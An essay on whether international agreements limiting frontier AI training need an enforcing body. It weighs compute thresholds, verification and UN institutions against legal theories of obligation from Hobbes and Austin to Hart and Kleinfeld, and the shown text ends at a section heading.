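# Whether international agreements on frontier AI need an enforcing body

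## What it means for an international agreement to bind

In an international agreement on frontier AI, states would limit or supervise the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No treaty yet caps the training of such systems, but governments now discuss limits openly. On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Council for safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be…* (2026).

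Critics often object that limits on AI would mean nothing unless someone could enforce them. This objection combines several claims, and a simple case helps separate them.

Suppose states A and B sign a treaty in which each promises that nobody on its territory will train an AI model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Two years later, A's intelligence service notices a new building in B with a heavy power supply and a cooling plant large enough for several thousand AI chips. B's government says the site only runs existing models for customers. A suspects that B is using it to train a new model well above the limit, but cannot tell from outside.

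*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

### Why anyone would count computation

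Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model handles a huge body of data well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a limit on computation above which states restrict or supervise training. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Leading developers passed that total in 2022, so A and B have made a demanding promise.

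The limit is conceivable because the arithmetic needs specialised chips, and few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. A and B could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow.

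Training computation is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what worry people. Training methods improve, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations some years from now will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. B could therefore keep to the limit and still end up with a system that A fears.

### Three senses of "bind"

A lawyer who says that a treaty between countries A and B binds B usually means that the treaty is valid law. A and B consented to it in the proper way, it is in force, and B has an obligation it did not have before. Somebody else may mean that the treaty gives B's government a reason not to train a larger model than the treaty allows. The reason might be the promise itself, B's reputation, or fear of what A will do. A political scientist is more likely to ask whether the treaty changes what B does, which requires comparing what B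 trains with what it would have trained without the treaty.

The answers can differ. If B is secretly training at 10²⁵, the treaty has failed to change its conduct but is still valid law, which is why A can call the training run a breach. If B never had enough chips to pass the limit, B complies perfectly but the treaty has changed nothing, so a perfect compliance record doesn't show that an agreement is effective. The two leaders could instead announce the same limit in a non-binding statement, which lawyers call soft law, as opposed to the hard law of treaties. If each side held back because it expected the other to resume training otherwise, the statement would change conduct without creating any legal obligation.

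Enforcement means imposing a burden or constraint on a violator, under the agreement or general international law, to secure compliance. People who say that an AI agreement needs enforcement may be making any of three claims.

- *Enforcement is constitutive.* This is a claim about validity. Enforcement is part of what makes a rule law, so a limit that nobody can enforce creates no legal obligation for B.
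- *Enforcement is necessary.* This is a claim about reasons and conduct. The treaty may be perfectly good law, but when B stands to gain a great deal from a larger model, only the prospect of paying for a breach will hold it back.
- *Enforcement is contingent.* Penalties change conduct under some agreements and add little under others. Much depends on how much B would gain by cheating and how soon A would find out.

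Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. If states kept many demanding treaties without expecting a penalty for breaking them, that would be strong evidence against the claim of necessity. But a theorist who holds the constitutive claim could accept all of those cases and reply that the states were keeping promises that were not law. Similarly, a conclusive legal argument that the treaty is valid will not reassure A about the building.

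All three claims also leave open who enforces the agreement. A might punish B on its own or with allies. So someone can think enforcement is essential and still see no need for a central body.

### How a treaty comes into being

The main rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. The requirement that international law govern the agreement excludes the many joint statements and memoranda that governments sign without meaning to create legal obligations, however solemn or important they are.

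In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If the two leaders were only stating a shared belief, they took on no legal obligation, though the understanding could still influence what their armed forces do.

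States negotiating a treaty first adopt its text. If A and B are the only two negotiating, both must accept it; a large conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. Each state must then consent to be bound before it can become a party. A signature is enough if the treaty says so. Otherwise the state signs first and ratifies later, often after its legislature has approved. Between signing and ratifying, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, so B could hardly use those months for one enormous training run. The treaty enters into force on the date or under the conditions that the negotiating states have chosen or, if they chose none, once all of them have consented to be bound.

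Once a treaty between states A and B is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. Under the heading *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), it provides that "Every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it" and that they must perform it "in good faith". Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. B's government could not defend a breach by pointing out that its statutes allow private companies to train whatever they like. A third state, C, has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents, even if it has more chips than A and B together.

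Article 26 of the Vienna Convention cannot be the original source of the duty to keep treaties, because the convention is itself a treaty and would have to bind its parties before any article in it could. The drafters seem to have seen this, since the preamble describes the rule as already "universally recognized". The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so the rule binds it as customary law, a general practice that states accept as legally required.

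The convention also has a closed list of grounds on which a state may attack a treaty's validity, including error, fraud, corruption or coercion of the state's representative, and conflict with the most basic norms of international law. The list does not include the lack of a penalty clause or of anyone to apply one. So under the rules that states themselves use, the treaty between A and B is valid law whether or not anybody can enforce it. A defender of the constitutive claim has to argue that states use the word "binding" too broadly in these rules.

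### What an enforcing body would do

Even if the agreement is valid, A still has a practical problem, which is the building. Dealing with it could involve four different kinds of work, which discussions of AI treaties often treat as one.

*Verification* is gathering evidence on whether the parties are keeping the agreement. Inspectors might visit the site, count the chips and check what they are running. Scher and Thiergart treat verification separately from enforcement, and say its purpose is to give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules. If B is under suspicion but telling the truth, good verification can also show A this before A retaliates.

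*Adjudication* is deciding a dispute. The inspectors may report that B ran three jobs of 5 × 10²³ operations, each building on the last. Even with these facts clear, A and B can still disagree about whether the jobs count as one training run above the limit or three runs below it. Somebody has to interpret the treaty, or each party will rely on its own reading.

*Compliance help* suits a party that wants to keep the agreement but is failing to. Perhaps a private firm in B did the training, and B's ministry had no register of chips and no staff able to read a data centre's logs. Money, staff training and technical advice would help more than a penalty, which would not give B the means to stop the firm.

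*Enforcement* begins when someone penalizes or constrains a violator. Another state might impose sanctions on the violator, stop selling it chips, or exclude it from the benefits of cooperation. Some scholars call this exclusion outcasting.

An enforcing body is a standing organisation with power to decide that a party has broken the agreement and to impose or order consequences. It might also run inspections and assistance programmes, but neither would make it an enforcing body. An inspectorate that only reports its findings to A and B is a verification body, however intrusive its visits are. A court that can only declare a breach is not an enforcing body either.

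Usage in the field is looser than this. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between the rules of an AI agreement, the institution that enforces them, settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking. But they also describe the technical mechanisms as ways to "verify and enforce compliance". Chip tracking can prevent B from ever assembling the chips it would need, even if nobody has the power to punish B afterwards.

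Political appeals can be just as hard to classify. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for common methods to verify risks and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". The call for verification is fairly clear, but "oversight" could mean anything from publishing reports to ordering a data centre to close.

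### The institutions that already exist

If states A and B signed a treaty, there would be no government above them. The Charter of the United Nations (1945) is based on the sovereign equality of its members, who promise to settle their disputes peacefully but can largely choose how, such as by negotiation, arbitration or going to court. If A complained that B had broken the treaty, there would be no police force to act on the complaint, and no court would have automatic authority to hear it.

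The International Court of Justice in The Hague, the principal court for disputes between states, can rule only if the states involved have consented. According to a handbook from the FDFA, Switzerland's foreign ministry, states can consent by referring a particular dispute to the Court by special agreement, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes there, or by filing a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Under Article 36 of the Court's *Statute*, such a declaration counts only in relation to other states that have accepted the same obligation. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 states in mid-2024. Neither the United States nor China has such a declaration in force. If A and B want the Court to rule on their AI treaty, the safest course is to write that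 into the treaty at the start, because a state with something to hide could later refuse consent.

Suppose state A wins a case against state B at the International Court of Justice. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, B must comply with the judgment. If B refuses, A can turn to the Security Council, a political body, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment.

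The Security Council is the closest thing to a general enforcing body. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, and once it finds a threat to the peace it can order measures against a state. A secret training run would not obviously qualify as such a threat. At the September meeting France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. But a decision to act needs nine of the fifteen votes and the concurrence of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is only promoting a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on coercive measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

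In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting armed rebels against Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. That October the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The judgment remained legally binding, but the Council did nothing to enforce it.

The veto is a central difficulty for frontier AI because the United States and China, the two leading developers, both have one. If B is either country, the Council cannot act against B without B's agreement. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the two governments also disagree about whether AI needs global guardrails at all. Their own arrangements are modest so far. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, according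 to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts interviewed for that article thought substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon.

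## The view that law must be enforced to be law

A long line of philosophers and jurists, and some politicians, would deny that the treaty between A and B is law if nobody can enforce it. Alexander Hamilton, arguing in 1787 for a stronger union of the American states, wrote that laws without a penalty for disobedience amount to "nothing more than advice or recommendation". *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* (Kleinfeld, 2011) lists Hamilton among the defenders of this view, along with the sociologist Max Weber and the jurist Hans Kelsen. The defenders disagree about who must enforce the law, which matters a good deal for AI.

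### Covenants without the sword

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagines two people with no power above them who make a covenant, each trusting the other to do something later. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes thinks promises alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed, and that people keep them mainly because they fear the consequences of breaking them, so "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He sees rulers as in the same position, watching one another like gladiators with their weapons pointed. A state that closes its largest training sites because another has promised to do the same takes the risk Hobbes describes.

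Hobbes gives two accounts of what this does to the obligation. In chapter 15 he writes that covenants become valid only once a civil power is strong enough to compel people to keep them. On that account, the treaty never bound B. In chapter 14, though, he writes that a covenant between people with no common power becomes void upon "reasonable suspicion". The suspicion must come from something that happened after the promise, because a fear that didn't stop someone from promising can't excuse him from performing. A and B both knew when they signed that there was no world government, so by this test its absence releases neither of them, though the new building might.

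Hobbes accepts that some promises bind even when no power enforces them. A prisoner whose captor frees him in return for a promised ransom must pay it. A weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. The ransom is the easier case, because the captor has already done his part. Under a limit on AI training, neither side ever finishes its part, because each must keep holding back for as long as the treaty lasts, and either can stop at any time.

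### Law as a command

The English jurist John Austin gave this view its standard legal form in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defines a command as a wish expressed by someone who has the power and intention to harm the other person for ignoring it. The threatened harm is the sanction, and being under a duty means being liable to it. The harm need not be large or likely, since "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough. Rewards don't create duties, so if one state offered another cheap chips in return for restraint, the second would have a motive to hold back but no duty to do so. A statute that declares something a crime but attaches no punishment is, for Austin, only a kind of counsel.

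Austin defined law in the strict sense as the general commands that a sovereign gives to its subjects. A sovereign is a person or body that most of a community habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. According to *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011), international law fails Austin's test because the community of nations is too indefinite a body to issue commands and no sovereign stands above states. Austin preferred to call the subject "positive international morality".

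Austin wrote that states that break international law have reason to fear general hostility, but he did not think this made it law. Adding a penalty clause to the treaty between A and B would therefore not turn it into law in his sense. That would require B to have a superior that it was in the habit of obeying. An enforcing body that A and B set up together, and could ignore whenever they liked, would not be such a superior.

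Kelsen thought that law requires sanctions but not a sovereign. He called law an "organization of force" and, as Adams explains in *The Efficacy Condition*, thought that every legal rule was at bottom an instruction to apply a sanction when certain conduct occurs. But the organisation could be very loose. In his *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen treated reprisals and war as the sanctions of international law, which injured states apply themselves, much as families did in societies that had no police. So for Kelsen the treaty can be law if international law authorises A to act against B after a breach. A definition of law can therefore include sanctions without requiring a central body to apply them.

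### Hart's case against Austin

For over a century, many legal philosophers held something close to Austin's view. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against it in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and according to Schauer's *The Best Laid Plans* (2010), most people in the field now think he refuted it.

*How to Explain Things with Force* (Greenberg, 2016) recounts Hart's best-known example, in which a gunman demands someone's wallet. The victim is obliged to hand it over, in the sense that refusing would be foolish, but has no obligation to do so. If A threatened to bomb B's data centres, B might be obliged in the same sense to stop training, even though it had never promised anything. Austin could reply that a gunman is not a sovereign, but his definition of duty mentions only a wish and a credible threat.

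An obligation can also exist without any chance of a sanction. Suppose B has signed the treaty, has bribed the only inspector, and is certain that nobody will ever find out about its training run. By Austin's definition, B no longer has a duty, because it faces no chance of harm. It seems much more natural to say that B is violating its duty without risk. Hart concluded that a sanction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an obligation, and he explained obligation by people's acceptance of rules instead.

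His other main objection is that many laws don't order anyone to do anything. Rules about wills, contracts and companies give people powers they don't have to use. Much of the law of treaties works this way, telling states how to create an obligation if they want one. Austin had suggested that invalidity is itself a sanction, so that a state which botches its ratification suffers the "penalty" of having no treaty. Greenberg thinks that Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, has made the best case for this idea. Hart's answer to it was that a law against theft would still be an intelligible rule without its penalty, but the rules on ratification would not be rules at all without invalidity, because any piece of paper would then be a treaty.

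Hathaway and Shapiro add that Austin's theory fits domestic law badly too. Legislators regularly pass laws that apply to themselves, which is hard to explain if a law is an order from one person to another. The US Constitution limits what even the American people can do, so the country has no sovereign in Austin's sense. If international law isn't law because it lacks such a sovereign, American law isn't law either.

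These arguments refute Austin's explanation of obligation, but they don't quite show that a legal system could do without enforcement altogether. To show that, the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a society of angels that has a legislature and courts but needs no sanctions because its members are so conscientious. Hathaway and Shapiro find the example convincing but leave it aside, because many people feel that the angels have law and others feel just as strongly that they don't.

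### The Modern State Conception

Hathaway and Shapiro then restate the objection so that it no longer depends on commands or sovereigns. They argue that critics of international law usually require a legal system to enforce its rules through its own officials, and require those officials to be able to use physical force. They call this the Modern State Conception of law because it describes a modern state, with its police and prisons. They quote John Bolton, an American official and lawyer, who argued in 2000 that treaties are not "legally" binding because there is no procedure for enforcing them as there is for a broken contract.

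This form of the objection is more careful than Austin's. It requires only that most rules have enforcement behind them, so a system can still be law if a few of its rules do not. It also doesn't assume that people obey out of fear. A rule has enforcement behind it if a chain of further rules leads from it to an official who may use force. For example, a driver must pay for parking. If she doesn't, she must pay a fine, and if she ignores the fine, the police may seize her car.

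The AI treaty might forbid B to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, require B to dismantle the site if it does, and authorize officers of an international AI agency to enter by force and remove the chips if B refuses. These rules would satisfy the Modern State Conception. If the last rule instead allowed A to stop selling chips to B, the treaty would meet neither of the conception's demands, because A is not the agency and an export ban is not physical force.

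Very little international law meets the standard of the Modern State Conception, which requires a legal system to enforce its rules through its own use of force. The World Trade Organization can authorise a member to raise tariffs against another member that has broken the rules, but its own staff collect no fines and arrest nobody. The United Nations was supposed to come closer, because its founders expected members to place armed forces at the Security Council's disposal, with a Military Staff Committee to direct them. The Cold War ended that plan, and member states now carry out the Council's military measures themselves. A critic who applies the Modern State Conception to an AI treaty is therefore asking for an agency able to use force inside the United States or China, which is much more than a body that can order sanctions.

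Hathaway and Shapiro reply that this conception doesn't fit even the history of domestic law. Medieval Iceland had no police and left private people to act against outlaws. The Catholic Church enforced its canon law largely by excommunication, which is a form of outcasting. Medieval Icelandic law and canon law are both widely accepted as legal systems, so a definition that excludes them is probably too narrow. Kleinfeld raises a fair doubt about whether these examples count against the second demand, that law be enforced by violence. Icelanders were free to kill a full outlaw, and secular courts in England punished people whom the Church had excommunicated, so violence may have mattered more to enforcement than exclusion did. But the examples still count strongly against the first demand, that a legal system's own officials enforce its law, because the Icelandic killers were not officials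 and the English courts did not belong to the Church.

### Kleinfeld's definition of enforcement

Hathaway and Shapiro grant for the sake of argument that law needs enforcement, but they never say what enforcement is. Kleinfeld tries to define it, starting from its purpose. In his account, people enforce a law to make its requirements a reality, which he calls *actuality*.

For a law to be enforced, some power has to bring about what it requires; it isn't enough that the result occurs. Suppose a thief steals a painting from a museum and a court orders its return, in a society that routinely ignores such orders. A car carrying the painting then crashes, and the painting flies back into the museum. The painting has been returned, but nobody has enforced the order. Kleinfeld understands power broadly, so enforcement need not involve punishment. If Congress passes a statute creating a consumer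 protection agency, officials enforce it when they find the money, choose the leaders and rent the offices.

Suppose an art lover pleads with the thief so eloquently that he gives the painting back. She had power over him, but even if she could persuade every thief she met, the power would be hers and not the law's. Kleinfeld concludes that the power must be *legally constituted*, meaning that some legal rule requires or permits its use against the violator. A prosecutor's power qualifies because the law creates the office. Private people can have such power too, as when a sheriff in the American West formed a posse.

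The same test distinguishes enforcement from other ways B's secret training run might end. A fire might destroy the cooling plant, B's own scientists might talk their minister into stopping, or A might halt its chip exports under a treaty clause that allows this after a breach. Only the export halt is enforcement. Damage to B's reputation would not be enforcement either. Kleinfeld similarly argues that public scorn might have pushed President Nixon to obey the Supreme Court's order to hand over the Watergate tapes, but that it would not have been *legal* enforcement.

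### Constitutive but not strictly necessary

Kleinfeld argues that enforcement is constitutive of law but not strictly necessary to it. He explains this apparent contradiction by comparing law with other things we define partly by their values. Love or commitment is part of what makes a group of relatives a family, and equality is part of what makes a government a democracy. Such things exist by degrees. A country can be more or less democratic, and at some point it is no longer a democracy.

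Kleinfeld thinks law is made up of four values: efficacy (his name for enforcement properly understood), legitimate authority, moral good sense, and enough objectivity to distinguish law from politics. A rule can be weak on any one of these and still be law, and it stops being law only when too many of them are too weak.

Kleinfeld's opening argument that law can exist without enforcement is not very strong. He points out that law exists even though nobody enforces any law perfectly, and concludes that enforcement cannot be strictly necessary. But this only shows that perfect enforcement isn't necessary. A critic could agree that plenty of burglars escape and still insist that law requires some enforcement. Kleinfeld answers that enforcement is so patchy, even in well-run states, that it may be unreasonable to insist on it at any level, but patchy enforcement is still some enforcement.

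The comparison with the other values supports his position better. Custom can be law even though no authority clearly issued it, and a foolish statute is still law. If rules can have these weaknesses and still be law, anyone who thinks unenforced rules can never be law must explain why enforcement is different.

So the position is stable, but it supports critics of AI treaties less than they want. Kleinfeld agrees with them that enforcement is part of what makes a rule law, but he doesn't conclude that an unenforceable limit creates no obligation. On his view, the lack of enforcement counts against the treaty but must be weighed against the consent of both governments, the good sense of the limit and the clarity of its terms. He doesn't say how much each should count, which leaves hard cases unresolved.

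His scale also treats willing compliance oddly. If A and B both keep the treaty because they think it is wise, they do what it demands, which was supposed to be the point of enforcement, but no legally constituted power has acted. Such a treaty should not rank as less of a law than one that A keeps punishing B for breaking.

### Coercion as a typical feature of law

In *The Force of Law* (2015), the book Greenberg reviews, Schauer accepts that law without coercion is possible but still defends the importance of coercion. He objects that philosophers have looked only for features that every possible legal system must have. Coercion is everywhere in actual legal systems, and Schauer thinks a good account of law should explain what is typical of it as well as what is essential.

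Schauer also argues that people rarely obey the law just because it is the law. Most of us refrain from murder for moral reasons and would do so even if it were legal. He says that to find real obedience, we should look for people who do something they believe is wrong simply because the law requires it, and he expects to find few of them. If he is right, coercion is the main way law changes what people do.

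Greenberg agrees that such people are rare but thinks Schauer has missed the possibility that a law can give people new moral reasons by changing the facts that matter morally. Suppose that A dismantles its largest clusters once the treaty is in force. If B then trains in secret, it takes unfair advantage of A's restraint, which the same training run would not have done a year earlier. B's government could hold back for this reason even if it feared no penalty and had no special reverence for treaties.

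Greenberg thinks coercion helps explain how legal systems can create moral reasons. Under the AI treaty, for example, fairness gives B a reason to hold back only if A is actually holding back too, and the prospect of a penalty might help ensure that A does.

Schauer's argument is mostly about how people behave, so it gives more support to the claim that law needs enforcement in practice than to the claim that enforcement is part of what law is. He is also willing, with some caution, to count the Mafia, the American Contract Bridge League and the World Trade Organization as having law, and by that standard a treaty between two governments should easily qualify.

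### Whether each agreement has to be effective

Many people, even Hart, accept a weaker condition, which is that a legal system exists only if it is broadly effective. If revolutionaries proclaim a new constitution and everybody ignores them, they have only attempted to create a legal order. Adams compares them to someone who appoints himself referee of a game whose players ignore him.

What counts as effective is less settled. Hart asked whether people generally obey the law. Kelsen also counted a rule as effective if courts punish those who break it. Adams sides with Kelsen, pointing out that no one doubts the United States legal system is in force even though it imprisons a great many people. He adds that the ability to enforce a rule should count, since a prosecutor may decide not to bring a case. On his account, a legal system is effective if most of its laws are obeyed, enforced or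 enforceable.

This condition applies to the legal system as a whole, not to each rule in it. A speed limit is still law when drivers ignore it. Some legal systems let a rule lapse after long disuse, but as Adams notes, this doesn't mean that the rule was valid because people followed it. The treaty between A and B gets its legal force from the general law of treaties, so the system that has to be effective is international law as a whole. Adams thinks it meets this condition as long as states meet a minimum standard of obedience. Because international law has no courts with compulsory jurisdiction, it depends on obedience much more than domestic law does, and he regards it as real law but relatively fragile.

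A sceptic does have one good reply, which is that international law might be in force among most states but not over the United States and China. Adams allows that a legal system may control fewer people than it claims to. His example is Yap, a group of Micronesian islands that the United States once administered. Yap had a full legal code copied from American law, but most islanders knew little about it and settled their problems by traditional means. Adams suggests that the system existed, but with a much smaller reach than it claimed.

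This objection would be serious if the sceptic could show that the two countries disregard international law generally, including their trade agreements, their air traffic rules and each other's diplomatic immunity. Evidence that one of them would cheat on an AI treaty would not be enough, just as widespread speeding does not show that a city has no law.

Some philosophers still require more than effectiveness. Kenneth Himma argues that law must authorise coercive enforcement, and therefore doubts that international law qualifies. *The Nature of Law and Potential Coercion* (2020) offers a weaker condition, that law must be the kind of thing suited to coercive institutions, whether or not it has any. *Enforcement and the Existence of a Legal System* (2002), a doctoral thesis, defends a theory based on enforcement and argues that Austin is more plausible than his reputation suggests. But it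 too treats enforcement as a condition for a legal *system* to exist, and a treaty without a penalty clause could easily belong to such a system.

### The treaty between A and B

On the best reading of these arguments, B has a legal obligation not to train above 10²⁴ operations, even if the treaty has no penalty clause and no agency enforces it. A critic can still deny this by adopting Austin's definition or the Modern State Conception. But then almost every other treaty isn't law either, including many that states keep without much trouble, so the critic hasn't identified a defect specific to AI agreements.

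A clause that let A cut off chip sales after a breach would make the treaty more of a law on Kleinfeld's scale, but the limit would be binding even without it. A could still call the training run a breach and demand that B stop, and B could not answer that the treaty was only advice.

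## The view that agreements bind without enforcement

Hart argued that people have an obligation under a rule because they and those around them accept it as a standard for how to behave, not because they fear a penalty.

Hart describes an observer who watches a street and notices that cars usually stop when a light turns red. The observer can predict the traffic, much as someone predicts rain from dark clouds, but misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. Hart calls the drivers' outlook the internal point of view. Austin's theory leaves it out because it describes a duty as the observer would, as a forecast of what happens to people who disobey.

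Some accepted rules, such as those of grammar, create no obligations. *Hart's Criticisms of Austin and the Realists*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, lists the features Hart thought distinguish rules that do: they matter to social life, people put pressure on those who break them, and they may require people to do things they don't want to do. So Hart thought an obligation depends on pressure against breaking the rule, but that this pressure need not come from an organised system of penalties.

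B's reply about the new building is evidence of acceptance in this sense. B says the site only runs existing models, which would be pointless to say if it thought the treaty did not bind it. Raponi's *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?* (2015) says that states generally behave this way. They hide the facts or dispute what the rule covers, as the United States did when it argued that the right of self-defence allowed a pre-emptive war on Iraq. B may be lying, but the lie is only useful because other governments take the limit seriously.

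Kleinfeld's *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* draws a different lesson from the internal point of view. Lawyers feel very strongly that enforcement is part of law, and Kleinfeld thinks a theory that respects participants' experience should account for that feeling. This demand is reasonable, but what it implies depends on which lawyers one asks. A foreign ministry's legal adviser works mostly with rules that no court or police force enforces, and still distinguishes binding rules from non-binding ones.

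### Hart's chapter on international law

Hart discussed international law in chapter 10 of *The Concept of Law*. He conceded that it has no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no central system of sanctions, but still thought it was law. In his view, the proof that binding rules exist in a society is that people think of, speak of and use them as binding.

Hart also rejected Austin's suggestion that the rules of international law are really a kind of morality. *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* (Payandeh, 2010) explains why. The rules are often technical and morally indifferent, they draw arbitrary lines, and states can change them deliberately. The AI treaty fits this description. Nobody thinks that going from 9 × 10²³ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations makes a training run immoral, and A and B could move the line next year by amending the treaty.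 Legal and moral judgments can also conflict. In Raponi's example, someone might consider NATO's intervention in Kosovo both morally right and unlawful.

Hart also argued that states need sanctions less than individuals do. People are roughly equal in strength and live close together, with many chances to hurt one another and escape. Without organised punishment, those who kept the rules would be at the mercy of those who didn't. States differ greatly in strength, so no system of sanctions could guarantee that the powerful ones obeyed. Violence between states is also public, may draw in other countries and has unpredictable results, so governments already have strong reasons to avoid it. Hart concluded that the threat of sanctions would add little to these deterrents, and that using sanctions would be very risky.

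This argument is much weaker for AI. An invasion is impossible to hide, but B's training run takes place inside a building that A can't see into. That makes B more like one of Hart's individuals, who has a good chance of breaking the rules without being caught. Raponi adds that a state can't change its name and move away as a dishonest trader can, but this only helps if somebody finds out what the state did. Hart's confidence that states can manage without sanctions therefore depends on violations being hard to hide, though his account of obligation does not.

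### What the angels need law for

Raz's society of angels is meant to show that law could exist without any sanctions. As Raponi explains it, the angels always do what they think is right, but they can be mistaken about what that is. They also pursue their own interests when they think it right to do so. They therefore get into disputes and sometimes injure one another by accident. They need a legislature to choose common rules and judges to apply them. But if a judge orders an angel to pay compensation, the angel will pay, so punishment is unnecessary.

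Even if A and B were this conscientious, they would still need their treaty to settle questions on which well-meaning parties can disagree. Both might want to avoid dangerous models but disagree about whether the limit should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, or about whether B's three jobs of 5 × 10²³ operations count as one run.

Raponi concludes that impartial interpretation matters more to a legal order than force does. Someone has to determine what a rule requires before anyone can know whether there is a breach to punish. On this view, a treaty that gave its parties an independent tribunal but no penalties would have the more important of the two.

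Schauer and another legal theorist, Ekow Yankah, object that coercion is what sets legal obligations apart from moral ones. Raponi replies that employers, churches and clubs also punish people who break their rules, while much of constitutional law has no punishment attached. A better test is whether somebody created the obligation by a recognised legal procedure, as states do when they make a treaty. A private promise between two presidents may not qualify.

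Raz's example of the angels shows that law and punishment are different things, but its admirers sometimes overstate its use. It can't show how a government would behave if it badly wanted a better AI model than its rival's. Raz himself thought a legal system without sanctions was logically possible but humanly impossible.

### Why a breach is unlawful even if nothing follows

Under *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that treaties must be kept, a state is bound because it consented to a treaty that is in force. If it trains a model above the treaty's limit, it breaches the treaty, whether or not another party finds out, complains or retaliates.

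B also takes on new duties from the moment of the breach, even if no court ever hears the case. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), B must stop the breach and make reparation for the injury, and it must still perform the original obligation. If A and B had only issued a joint statement, A could accuse B of bad faith but would have no claim to reparation.

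A critic may say that this merely adds more unenforced duties to the first, but domestic law also eventually reaches duties that nobody enforces. In Hathaway and Shapiro's parking example, each rule is backed by another, until the police have a duty to seize the driver's car. If they don't, the law may have no further response, but the officers have still failed in a legal duty. If every duty needed a penalty behind it, there would have to be an endless series of officials, each ready to punish the one before.

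Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson make a broader version of this argument in *Law for States* (2009). They point out that American courts command neither money nor troops, so they can't force a president to obey the constitution. Hathaway and Shapiro think this goes too far, because impeachment, elections and budget cuts can coerce officials without physical force. That seems right, but legislators and voters are free not to use these powers, and the constitution would still bind a president whom Congress was too timid to impeach.

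### Whether the rule can ground itself

The duty to keep treaties can't come from Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, since the convention is itself a treaty. An obvious alternative is consent. The German jurist Georg Jellinek argued in 1880 that a state binds itself by an act of self-limitation. According to Payandeh, Hart replied that such an act creates an obligation only if there is already a rule that such acts are binding. A state's consent explains why a particular treaty binds it, but not why consent has that effect.

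Kelsen tried to stop the regress with a basic norm, a fundamental rule that gives all the others their validity. According to Mitchell's *International Law as a Coercive Order* (2019), in 1920 Kelsen took this norm to be *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that agreements must be kept. By 1945 he had replaced it with the formula that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved, and he treated the duty to keep treaties as one rule of custom among others. Hart rejected both versions. Many international obligations don't come from agreements, so the duty to keep agreements can't support them all. He thought the formula about custom only repeats that states accept certain rules.

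Hart argued that *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) needs no further rule behind it. In his view, it binds because states accept it, and their acceptance is a fact about how they behave. He thought this left international law as a set of rules without the single test that domestic systems use to identify valid law. Raponi considers him too pessimistic, since the Vienna Convention and the Statute of the International Court of Justice now provide much of what he found missing.

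So the rule can't be the source of its own authority, but neither can the fundamental rules of domestic law. A court can trace a statute to the constitution, but it must simply accept the constitution. The main danger to a rule that rests on acceptance is that states might stop accepting it. That would happen if governments generally treated signatures as meaningless, but not if B cheated on one treaty.

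### Why states usually comply

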